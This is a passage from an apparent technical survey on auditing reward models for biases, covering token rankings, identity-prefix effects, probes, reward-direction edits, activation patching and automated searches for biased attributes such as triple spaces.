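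A model with no particular bias towards relationships might still rank communion words above agency words, because "love" is a conventional answer to such questions and "capability" isn't. Christian and colleagues instead compared how different models ranked the same list, which cancels any advantage the words have in all models. They found that models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than models built on Gemma did.

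When the question asked for the worst thing, the differences for agency, communion and care reversed, as a difference in values predicts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a preference for certain words rather than for what the words stand for. Positive questions alone would not have shown this.

The original study used too few questions for statistical inference, according to Christian and colleagues. In the new study they used 54, made by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "in the world", and three ways of asking for one word, in positive and negative versions. This guards against results that depend on one particular phrasing. But all 54 ask for the best or worst thing there is, so the results may not hold for other questions, such as what makes a good employee.

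The Big Two dictionary contains stems such as "win\*", which would match "winter" and "wing", so the researchers completed the stems by hand. To test whether they could use the lists to detect a preference they had planted, they fine-tuned a Gemma 2 language model to answer with ten words from the authority list, then measured which words had become more likely on prompts they had held back. Of the ten lists of virtues and vices in the dictionary, only the authority list showed a change. This was an easy test, because the planted words came from that list. It also used a language model rather than a reward model.

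### Whether one-word answers are too unusual

Reward models are trained on full responses, often several paragraphs long, so a score for a single token may be weak evidence of how they normally behave. A word alone also lacks the context that would make it appropriate. For example, a reward model might penalise "sex" as a one-word answer but still score a good explanation of contraception highly. A policy would also almost never write most of these tokens, so their scores would hardly affect its training.

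The objection is strongest for the bottom of the ranking. There is no reason to expect a meaningful order between a piece of code and the name of a group when both are far from anything in the training data. The objection is weaker for the top, because the prompt asks for one word and "love" is a normal reply.

An advantage of exhaustive search is that the researcher does not choose the examples. With counterfactual pairs, an auditor finds only the preferences they thought to test, and can consciously or unconsciously select responses that support their suspicion. Few people would have thought to test "sonder", or to check whether "Jews" scores badly as an answer to both questions. The researcher still chooses the question, although using 54 prompts reduces that freedom. They also choose which of the many thousands of results to report, although the word lists remove much of that choice.

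Christian and colleagues also looked for longer responses with extreme scores by running an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient on GRM-Gemma2-2B. The algorithm starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens for others that should raise (or lower) the score. The highest-scoring responses to the question about the best thing again featured love, and replies that called the question subjective scored well for both "best" and "worst". Strings of code again scored lowest.

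This is some evidence that the patterns extend beyond one token, but it comes from one model and a few searches. Many of the responses were ungrammatical, and nobody tested the framing or frequency effects on longer text. Token search is therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. An auditor who notices that group names score badly could put each name into the same full-length answer and compare the scores, as with any other counterfactual pair.

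### A cue about who is speaking

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, used full-length responses. They added a short statement such as "I am a woman." and measured how it changed a reward model's preference. The statement came before the response rather than the user's request, so it describes the person answering. To study the effect of the user's identity, an auditor would have to put the statement in the prompt and measure how the score gap between two fixed responses changes, as in the kettle example.

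Kumar and colleagues trained their own reward models, which take the prompt and both responses as a single input. They score each pair in both orders, and the preferred response is the one that produces the higher score when it comes first.

For the first, both responses are the same text with different prefixes. A model that ignores the prefix should choose each one half the time, so the measure is

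winrate deviation = share of pairs in which the first prefix wins − 0.5

For the second, one prefix goes on the response people preferred and another on the one they rejected. The measure is the change in accuracy compared with using no prefixes:

accuracy deviation = accuracy with prefixes − accuracy without

We need both measurements because even a tiny preference for the prefix can decide every pair when the two responses are otherwise identical. The change in accuracy shows whether the prefix can outweigh real differences between responses.

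The main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes as the measure of preference. It scored the prefix "I am a woman." above no prefix 98.8% of the time and above "I am a man." 90.5% of the time, and it scored "I am black." above "I am white." 79.4% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered accuracy from 79% to 61%. Adding it to both answers changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the loss came from the difference in prefixes.

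Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on the same data with seven base models. The table gives the average size of each deviation over all pairs of prefixes, ignoring direction. The maximum winrate deviation is 0.5.

| Base model | Accuracy | Winrate deviation, gender | Accuracy deviation, gender | Winrate deviation, race | Accuracy deviation, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 70.6% | 0.439 | 0.042 | 0.322 | 0.024 |
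| Flan-T5-Large | 79.5% | 0.479 | 0.110 | 0.484 | 0.123 |
| GPT-J-6B | 79.5% | 0.417 | 0.139 | 0.380 | 0.125 |
| Falcon-7B | 79.4% | 0.364 | 0.062 | 0.333 | 0.069 |
| Llama 7B | 79.1% | 0.454 | 0.096 | 0.409 | 0.118 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 0.441 | 0.053 | 0.366 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.9% | 0.374 | 0.058 | 0.335 | 0.077 |

Every model strongly preferred some prefixes to others, but the effect on accuracy varied by a factor of more than two, even among the six larger models. Cases where both responses have the same prefix lower the average accuracy deviation for Llama 2 7B. Without them, its gender figure rises from 0.053 to 0.079. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models are more resistant, but Llama 2 13B had slightly higher accuracy deviations than Llama 2 7B.

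Which prefix the models preferred depended on their training data. On all four Reddit datasets that Kumar and colleagues tried, the models preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." and to no prefix. On HH-RLHF, where language models wrote the responses, they preferred no prefix to either. The order for race also changed, with black first on Reddit but white ahead of black on HH-RLHF, although these results were noisier. The base models had different preferences before preference training, and training on Reddit data made them similar. This suggests that the data produced the bias, although Kumar and colleagues had to measure the base models differently, by asking them which response was better.

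A preference for answers with a prefix over answers without one is hard to interpret. People giving advice on Reddit often mention their own experience, so "I am" may resemble the start of a popular comment. Prefixes such as "I am a plumber." would test this. That resemblance doesn't explain the preference for "woman" over "man", because the two prefixes have the same form and the rest of the answer is identical. Each group had only one prefix, so other wordings might give different results.

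Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen prefixes and the original label. A Llama 2 7B model trained this way had much smaller accuracy deviations and almost no preference between "woman" and "man", with little loss of accuracy. However, it came to prefer responses with no prefix, which is reasonable if the prefix adds nothing to the answer. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, but less than training with gender prefixes did. An auditor who tests a corrected model only with the prefixes used to correct it will therefore overestimate the improvement.

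## Probing the internal states of a reward model

The tests described so far compare only a reward model's scores. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can also study the numbers it computes on the way to a score. This can reveal what information the model has about a response, and sometimes lets the auditor remove a bias without retraining the model. But a network can hold a lot of information that never affects its scores, so the auditor has to check whether a property found inside the model affects them.

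### The reward direction

The last layer of a reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, called the final hidden state. In many models with eight billion parameters, h has 4,096 numbers. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a reward model's hidden state has only three numbers, for correctness, length and whether the answer is in French. The weights are 2, 0.5 and 0, and b is 0.

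| Response | Correctness | Length | French | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short, English | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Correct, short, French | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, long, English | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.0 |

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, called the reward direction. Only the component of h along this direction affects the score. Nadaf (2026) therefore measures everything against w in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. An ordinary language model has no equivalent single direction, because it produces a separate number for every token in its vocabulary.

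Three claims in this example are easy to confuse. The first is that the hidden state encodes a property, which is true of correctness, length and French, because all three can be read from it. The second is that the property lies along the reward direction, which is true of correctness and length but not of French. The third, which is the only causal claim, is that changing the property changes the score.

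The second claim does not settle the third. French has a weight of zero, but the earlier layers might recognise fewer correct answers when they are in French, which would lower the first number and therefore the score. In real hidden states, a property is usually spread over many numbers, so an auditor has to find its direction from examples. That direction may include other properties that tend to occur in the same examples.

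### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a reward model's hidden states encode a given property of a response. The auditor freezes the reward model, collects its hidden states for responses labelled for that property, and trains the probe to predict the labels from those states. If the probe then predicts the labels of new responses well, the hidden states encode the property.

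*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark built from such probes. It covers six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe is trained on about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and the test sets have 1,000 or 1,038. In the easier version, every property has two classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless".

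The table compares a reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a baseline built on the same language model. The second column gives the larger class's share of the training data, which is roughly the accuracy of a probe that always predicts that class.

| Property | Larger class | Baseline | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 58% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 60% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
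| Coherence | 68% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 87% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 75% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

Harmlessness is the only property that the probe predicts much better than always guessing the same label would. The 91.1% score for complexity may mean very little, because the probes for five other reward models all score exactly 90.9%, as they would if they labelled every response "basic" and 90.9% of the test responses were basic.

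Huo and colleagues conclude that preference training makes reward models represent human preferences effectively. But they describe the baselines as having had preference training too, so their comparison doesn't cleanly test its effect. The baseline probe also predicts harmlessness with 80.4% accuracy, so much of the information about harmlessness may come from the underlying language model.

Even a perfect probe would not reveal whether or how a property affects the score. A probe can detect verbosity equally well in a model that rewards long answers, penalises them or ignores length.

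The benchmark may still be useful for choosing a reward model. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each to train a policy, and found correlations above 0.8 between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate on every property. But the ten models came from only two base models and five amounts of training data. More data could raise both probe accuracy and win rate without one causing the other.

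They also use the hidden states to explain individual scores. For each property, they group labelled responses and calculate the centre of each group. If a new response lies close to a centre, they infer that its reward relies on that property. This doesn't follow, because the distance between two hidden states can depend on differences that are orthogonal to w and so don't affect the reward. The distances do seem to identify responses whose scores are unreliable. The policy's win rate was 62.5% when they dropped responses far from every centre during reinforcement learning, 57.3% when they dropped none, and 54.3% when they dropped the same number at random.

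### Directions and their labels

An auditor can test the second claim by measuring the cosine of the angle between a property's direction and w. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting examples, then added a multiple of each direction to the hidden states of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The slope is the change in the model's score per unit added.

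| Concept | Cosine with the reward direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

The slopes add almost nothing to the cosines, even though they look like causal evidence. Adding a direction v to the final hidden state must change the score by w · v, which is proportional to the cosine when the directions have the same length. For every concept in the table, the slope is between 2.8 and 2.95 times the cosine, as we would expect if the additions were made at or near the end of the network.

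The labels are also doubtful. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions raise the score. The model may score either tone above a neutral one, or the examples for both concepts may have contained something else it rewards, which the directions picked up. Similarly, agreement has the highest cosine, but Nadaf's test with actual text found that the same model strongly penalises sycophancy. That test had only two pairs, so it can't show which measurement is misleading.

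ArmoRM has 19 output heads, each trained for a different objective, and a gating network that decides how much weight each head gets for a given prompt. By default, Nadaf's library uses the plain average of the 19 heads' directions as the reward direction w. The largest cosine between this average and any concept direction was 0.080, and Nadaf infers that ArmoRM's reward does not align with any single concept. But the average may not be the direction ArmoRM uses for any actual prompt, which could also explain the small cosines.

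Developers label such a head with what they trained it to predict. If the responses that raters called helpful were usually long, a head labelled "helpfulness" could learn to respond to length. An auditor can check for this by lengthening responses without making them more helpful and seeing which heads give higher scores.

### Where the model computes its score

The same library can look for the parts of the network that produce a preference. Both models that Nadaf tested have 32 layers, and each layer has two components: an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final total is the hidden state that w turns into a score. The score is therefore a sum of 64 contributions, plus one from the original token and the constant b. (A normalisation step rescales the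 total before it reaches w, so the sum is exact only if we treat this scale as fixed.)

Component attribution multiplies each component's output by w to get its contribution. For both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 RewardBench pairs in every category. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses typically reached half its final size only after 90% of the layers. By this measure, the preference forms near the end of the network.

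Activation patching tests a component by intervening on it. The auditor runs the model on the preferred response but replaces one component's output with the output it gave for the other response, then measures how much the score changes. This gave a very different picture. For one Skywork pair about helpfulness, these were the leading components and their values in reward points:

| Rank | Component attribution | Activation patching |
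|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31: 5.60 | MLP, layer 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30: 1.90 | MLP, layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention, layer 0: 6.09 |

The layers are numbered from 0 to 31. On a pair about correctness, patching instead pointed to attention in the middle layers. Nadaf ranked all 64 components by both methods for one pair in each of three categories. The rank correlations were −0.45, −0.26 and −0.07 for Skywork and −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

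Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance, and explains the disagreement by redundancy, since other components can compensate for the loss of a late MLP but not for damage to an early layer. Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation step and w come after it. Replacing its output at the final token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. If the patching effect was close to zero, as Nadaf reports for the late MLPs, the two methods may not have measured comparable quantities. For example, the replacement may have missed the final token because the responses had different lengths.

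The large effects in the first layers are also hard to interpret. Replacing the output of layer 0 for a whole response gives the later layers a mixture of two texts whose words don't line up. The resulting 30.31-point change is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between the two responses in this category. This suggests that the patch disrupted the network's processing, so the result doesn't show that the preference is located in layer 0. The experiment used only three pairs per model, and it supports using both methods in an audit more strongly than it supports the location given by either one.

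*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also points to the early layers, using a different method. It searches for individual neurons whose activity correlates with one of five superficial features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Most of these neurons are in early layers, where one might expect a network to detect such simple features. The intervention then fixes each neuron's activity at its median value, so that it no longer varies between responses.

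The effects on accuracy were small. On RewardBench pairs where the better response is shorter, accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.4% for one reward model and from 77.9% to 78.0% for the other. A plain penalty on length raised the second model's accuracy to 85.1%. The neurons may therefore encode length without accounting for most of its effect on the score.

### Removing a direction

*One Bias After Another* tests the causal claim more directly, by finding a direction for each bias and removing it from the final hidden state. For length, *One Bias After Another* takes pairs of verbose and concise answers to the same question, averages the hidden states of each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. If p is this direction, the new hidden state is

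h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along p. Because the score is linear in h, the operation is equivalent to changing the weights from w to w − α(w · p)p. If p is at right angles to w, the scores don't change. In the example with three numbers, removing the length direction changes the weights to 2, 0 and 0, so the correct short answer scores 2.0 and the wrong long one scores 0.

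As with counterfactual pairs, the direction stands for length alone only if the verbose answers differ from the concise ones in nothing else.

#### Length

The length test uses school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect answer of about 170 to 180 words each, then rewrote the correct one at about 480 words on average. A reward model unaffected by verbosity should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after removing the length direction.

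| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, version 2 | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, had the familiar bias towards long answers. Its 83.7% accuracy came from scoring the longer answer higher, and fell to chance when the direction was removed. The four newer models had the opposite problem and often scored a verbose correct answer below a wrong one. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of them, but had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. Some of the original gap may be justified, since the verbose rewrites could have introduced errors or padding.

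The same correction can be wrong for other prompts. On RewardBench 2, removing the direction cut DeBERTa's overall correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. The change that stopped AllenAI-Llama-8B from penalising long mathematics answers therefore made it favour long responses more in general.

In best-of-n sampling, length bias matters only if it changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt. *One Bias After Another* tested this with 64 answers to each of 807 held-out mathematics problems. Removing the length direction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward within each problem from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of this gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models hardly changed.

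#### Uncertainty and confidence

To test for a bias against uncertainty, the researchers compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy in all five models, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the researchers removed the direction for hedging, the loss was within two points of zero for the four newer models, and hedging slightly improved DeBERTa's accuracy.

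The edited models were still sensitive to confidence. Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version on nearly every question in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whether its answer was right or wrong. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. So the edit removed a general dislike of hedging and left a more useful preference that depends on whether the model can identify the answer.

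The right strength for such edits has to be found separately for each model, as a related test shows. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether the model was right. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. With α = 1.5, both correlations fell to about zero.

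#### Position

Position bias is a preference for an option because of where it appears in a list. *One Bias After Another* measures it by moving the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and recording how much accuracy varies. On mathematics questions, linear correction reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points for DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. It barely changed for Skywork-Llama-8B, from 7.6 to 7.7. The paper classes position bias as correctable by this method, but this is only partly true of the newer models.

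#### Agreement with the user

The intervention failed on sycophancy. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question and counted how often the reward model then preferred that answer. Even on questions the models answered correctly without a suggestion, they followed a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

On MMLU, removing the direction for agreement made AllenAI-Llama-8B less likely to follow correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. It followed wrong suggestions on 36.2% of the questions it could answer, down from 50.0%, and correct suggestions on 37.2% of the questions it couldn't answer, down from 82.6%. On the mathematics questions, the edit made it follow wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

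This outcome is unsurprising because the researchers built the direction from examples that contrasted agreement with disagreement, regardless of whether the user was right. The direction therefore could not distinguish agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one. The result shows that this edit doesn't work, but one built from examples of mistaken agreement might.

#### Style

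The last bias concerns the writing styles of particular language models. For each response, the researchers calculated how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, and they correlated this number with the reward over 4,800 responses. The average size of the correlations was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This test has no reference judgement, so responses in that style may simply have been better.

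*One Bias After Another* classifies sycophancy and style as complex biases that one direction cannot capture, in contrast to length, uncertainty and position. As independent evidence, it reports the AUC of a linear classifier separating two classes of hidden states, before and after removing one direction. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the information about length.

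The other figures support the grouping less clearly. Style had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85 in the five models, and in four of them it fell to about 0.53 after one removal, much as the supposedly simple biases did. Position started at 0.64 and 0.65 in two models, lower than any of the style figures. For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, which is harder than separating verbose answers from concise ones. The difference between simple and complex biases may be real, but the classification of these five rests mainly on whether the particular edits worked.

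The edits did little damage to general accuracy. Combining several of them lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. An equivalence test of the kind described earlier ruled out a loss of five points or more. That margin is wide, since five points was the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

### Sparse features and edits to the reward head

Finding one direction at a time requires the auditor to suspect a bias first. A sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues used on embeddings of responses, can instead learn a large set of directions from a reward model's own hidden states. Used in this way, it has an extra advantage. If feature i has strength fᵢ in a response and direction dᵢ, the score is approximately

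r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + constant

Each feature therefore has a fixed value, w · dᵢ, which is the amount the score rises for each unit of the feature. A feature with strength 3 and a value of 0.4 contributes 1.2 points. An auditor can sort thousands of features by this value and read the responses in which the highest-valued features are strong. Nadaf's library can do this, but Nadaf lists the experiment as future work. The formula is only as accurate as the autoencoder's reconstruction, and people still have to work out from examples what each feature means.

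Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, decide in advance what some of the features should represent. They train a network like a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses. One feature must track differences in length, another differences in confidence, and so on. Rewritten responses, such as lengthened and shortened versions, determine which way each feature points. Another part of the training objective captures changes that all the rewrites share, so that the predefined features don't absorb the rewriter's habits. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier system, SARM, that uses sparse features to explain a reward model's decisions, but say that earlier sparse methods did not connect features to reusable corrections.

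For each attribute, the method finds the direction in which the hidden state varies with that attribute and subtracts part of that direction from w. *One Bias After Another* makes the same kind of edit but chooses the direction differently. The method makes each edit as strong as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the scores and applies the edits for those at the top.

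Liu and colleagues tested this on five reward models, none of them among the five in *One Bias After Another*. With several edits combined, accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 (from an average of about 33% to about 51%) on a set of human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred response, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. These gains were larger than those from two methods that retrain the reward model. On the human votes, the edits removed most of the effect of style, but on average they left the models no better than chance at choosing the response people preferred.

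These benchmarks focus on cases where superficial features mislead the reward model, so a model that overcorrects for those features would also do well on them. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, an existing correction for length raised one model's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 49.8% to 80.1%. On the easy part, where the better response also has the more attractive style, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Liu and colleagues' limit on lost accuracy guards against such an extreme result, but a test on both kinds of pairs would directly measure the loss on easy pairs.

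The method also chooses its edits without information about which responses in the new dataset are better. It can therefore show that length strongly influences the scores, but not whether the users who wrote those prompts wanted longer answers.

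## Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

Most of the tests described so far start with an attribute the auditor already suspects. *One Bias After Another*, for example, tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B mostly for biases that researchers had already studied in other models. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose attributes, test them and revise them. They found that the Skywork model tends to score an answer about politics higher when it has three spaces between words instead of one, which the tests in *One Bias After Another* could not have revealed.

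### Why a hypothesis needs new data

A language model can easily propose hundreds of attributes, but some will appear to affect the score by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 320 attributes that have no effect, each on 32 prompts, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Each average then has a standard error of 0.44, and the largest of 320 independent averages will typically be about 1.3 points. That would look like a serious bias, but on 32 new prompts the expected average for the same attribute would be zero.

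The auditor therefore has to test a hypothesis on data that weren't used to generate it. Held-out data no longer qualify if the auditor sees a disappointing result, rewords the hypothesis and tries again on the same prompts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes algorithms that let an analyst reuse held-out data safely by controlling access to them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a mechanism that reveals only whether each hypothesis passes. Wang and colleagues instead use separate prompts for the search, the choice of finalists and the final test.

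### How the search works

The search looks for attributes that the reward model prefers and a judge does not. The judge is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgement. For an attribute A, Wang and colleagues define

R(A) = average of [score with A − score without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response with A

A tie counts as half in J(A). The attribute is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

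Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as workplace emails and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate varied user prompts for each. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that separated the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues did not mention reward models or bias in its instructions, because doing so might have led it to repeat biases it had read about. They also reversed the scores it saw, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared worst. This encouraged it to list objectionable features of those answers. After merging similar proposals, they had 64 candidates per topic.

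To test a candidate attribute, a rewriting model adds it to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The original answer serves as the version without the attribute, since most of the attributes were rare in the originals. Reber and colleagues warned about this kind of single-rewrite comparison, because R(A) then includes the effect of any off-target change.

The next step keeps the candidates that do best on both measures. Suppose three candidates have these values:

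| Candidate | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The second candidate beats the third on both measures, so the search drops the third. Neither the first nor the second beats the other on both, so both stay. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier.

A language model then writes four variations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats on a new batch of prompts. After five rounds, ten candidates remain for each topic. Wang and colleagues compared this five-round search with three-round and one-round searches, keeping the total number of candidates at 320. The five-round search found the most biases and the strongest ones, but they ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

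### Requiring two rewriters to agree

During the search, only GPT-5-mini rewrote the answers, so an attribute could do well because of some other change GPT-5-mini tends to make while adding it. For the validation and the final test, Wang and colleagues added two rewriters from other companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They pooled the results from all three in the validation, but in the final test they required evidence of the effect with at least two of the three.

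The partial conjunction test formalises this requirement. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses it to check whether one algorithm beats another on at least a given number of datasets. Here the null hypothesis is that at most one rewriter shows a real effect. If that is true, at least two rewriters show no real effect, but the auditor doesn't know which ones.

*Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) gives the general method, which it credits to Benjamini and Heller. With three rewriters, the auditor calculates a p-value for each pair, testing the hypothesis that neither rewriter shows an effect, and takes the largest as the result. With the Bonferroni correction, the p-value for a pair is twice the smaller of the two rewriters' p-values. If the three rewriters' p-values are p₁ < p₂ < p₃, the pairs give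 2p₁, 2p₁ and 2p₂, so the result is 2p₂.

For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.6 give 0.0004. Wang and colleagues had 17 finalists, so they multiply this by 17 to get 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01 even though the effect is not significant with the third rewriter. The Bonferroni correction does not assume that the rewriters are independent, which matters because the score changes from any two of them had a correlation of about 0.5.

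### What the search found

Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached the final test. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table lists results in the order GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Topic | Attribute added | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 |
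| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.26 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opening that promises objective analysis "as an AI" | 1.16, 1.33, 1.32 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.40 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
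| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24, 1.05, 0.39 | 0.22, 0.36, 0.09 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a professional if distressed | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 2.07, 1.77, 0.58 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.16 |
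| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that lead to discovery | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 |

Two of the ten are weaker than they look. For the encouragement to gather evidence, the rewrites by GPT-5-mini and Claude raised the reward, while the judge disliked the rewrites by GPT-5-mini and Grok. Each test had two rewriters in agreement, but only GPT-5-mini's rewrites showed both effects. The same is true of the mistakes that lead to discovery. An auditor can avoid this by taking the larger of the reward model's and the judge's p-values for each rewriter, and applying the partial conjunction test to those. Judging by the published figures, the other eight would still pass.

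Using a single rewriter, GPT-5-mini, during the search also affected the results. Its rewrites produced the largest increase in reward for 12 of the 17 finalists, compared with about six expected if the rewriters were equivalent. The most extreme case was a set of TikTok ideas written as long paragraphs. The reward rose by 6.37 points with GPT-5-mini but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two, and this finalist failed the partial conjunction test. GPT-5-mini may make stronger edits, but the search would also favour attributes that suited the way it edits.

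### Triple spaces

The search reached triple spaces in four steps. The table gives R(A) and J(A) on the batch of prompts used at each step.

| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

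The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only promising candidates would have dropped them and never reached the third. The sequence began because one of the sampled answers contained a typo, so another run could easily have missed it.

On the test prompts, triple spaces raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27 points, and the judge preferred the spaced version only 2% of the time. Off-target changes are unlikely to explain the increase, since the rewriter only has to insert spaces and the three rewriters gave very similar results.

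Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The average change in score ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive for 11 topics, clearly negative for seven and uncertain for two. The average over all 20 was 0.07 points, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

Triple spaces could make any text harder for the reward model to assess and pull its score towards some middle value, raising low scores and lowering high ones. This could explain the pattern even if the model does not favour spaces as such. In the published examples about politics, the original answers are often refusals to give an opinion, which may score low to begin with. An auditor could check this explanation by plotting each change against the original score.

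### Descriptions that are too narrow

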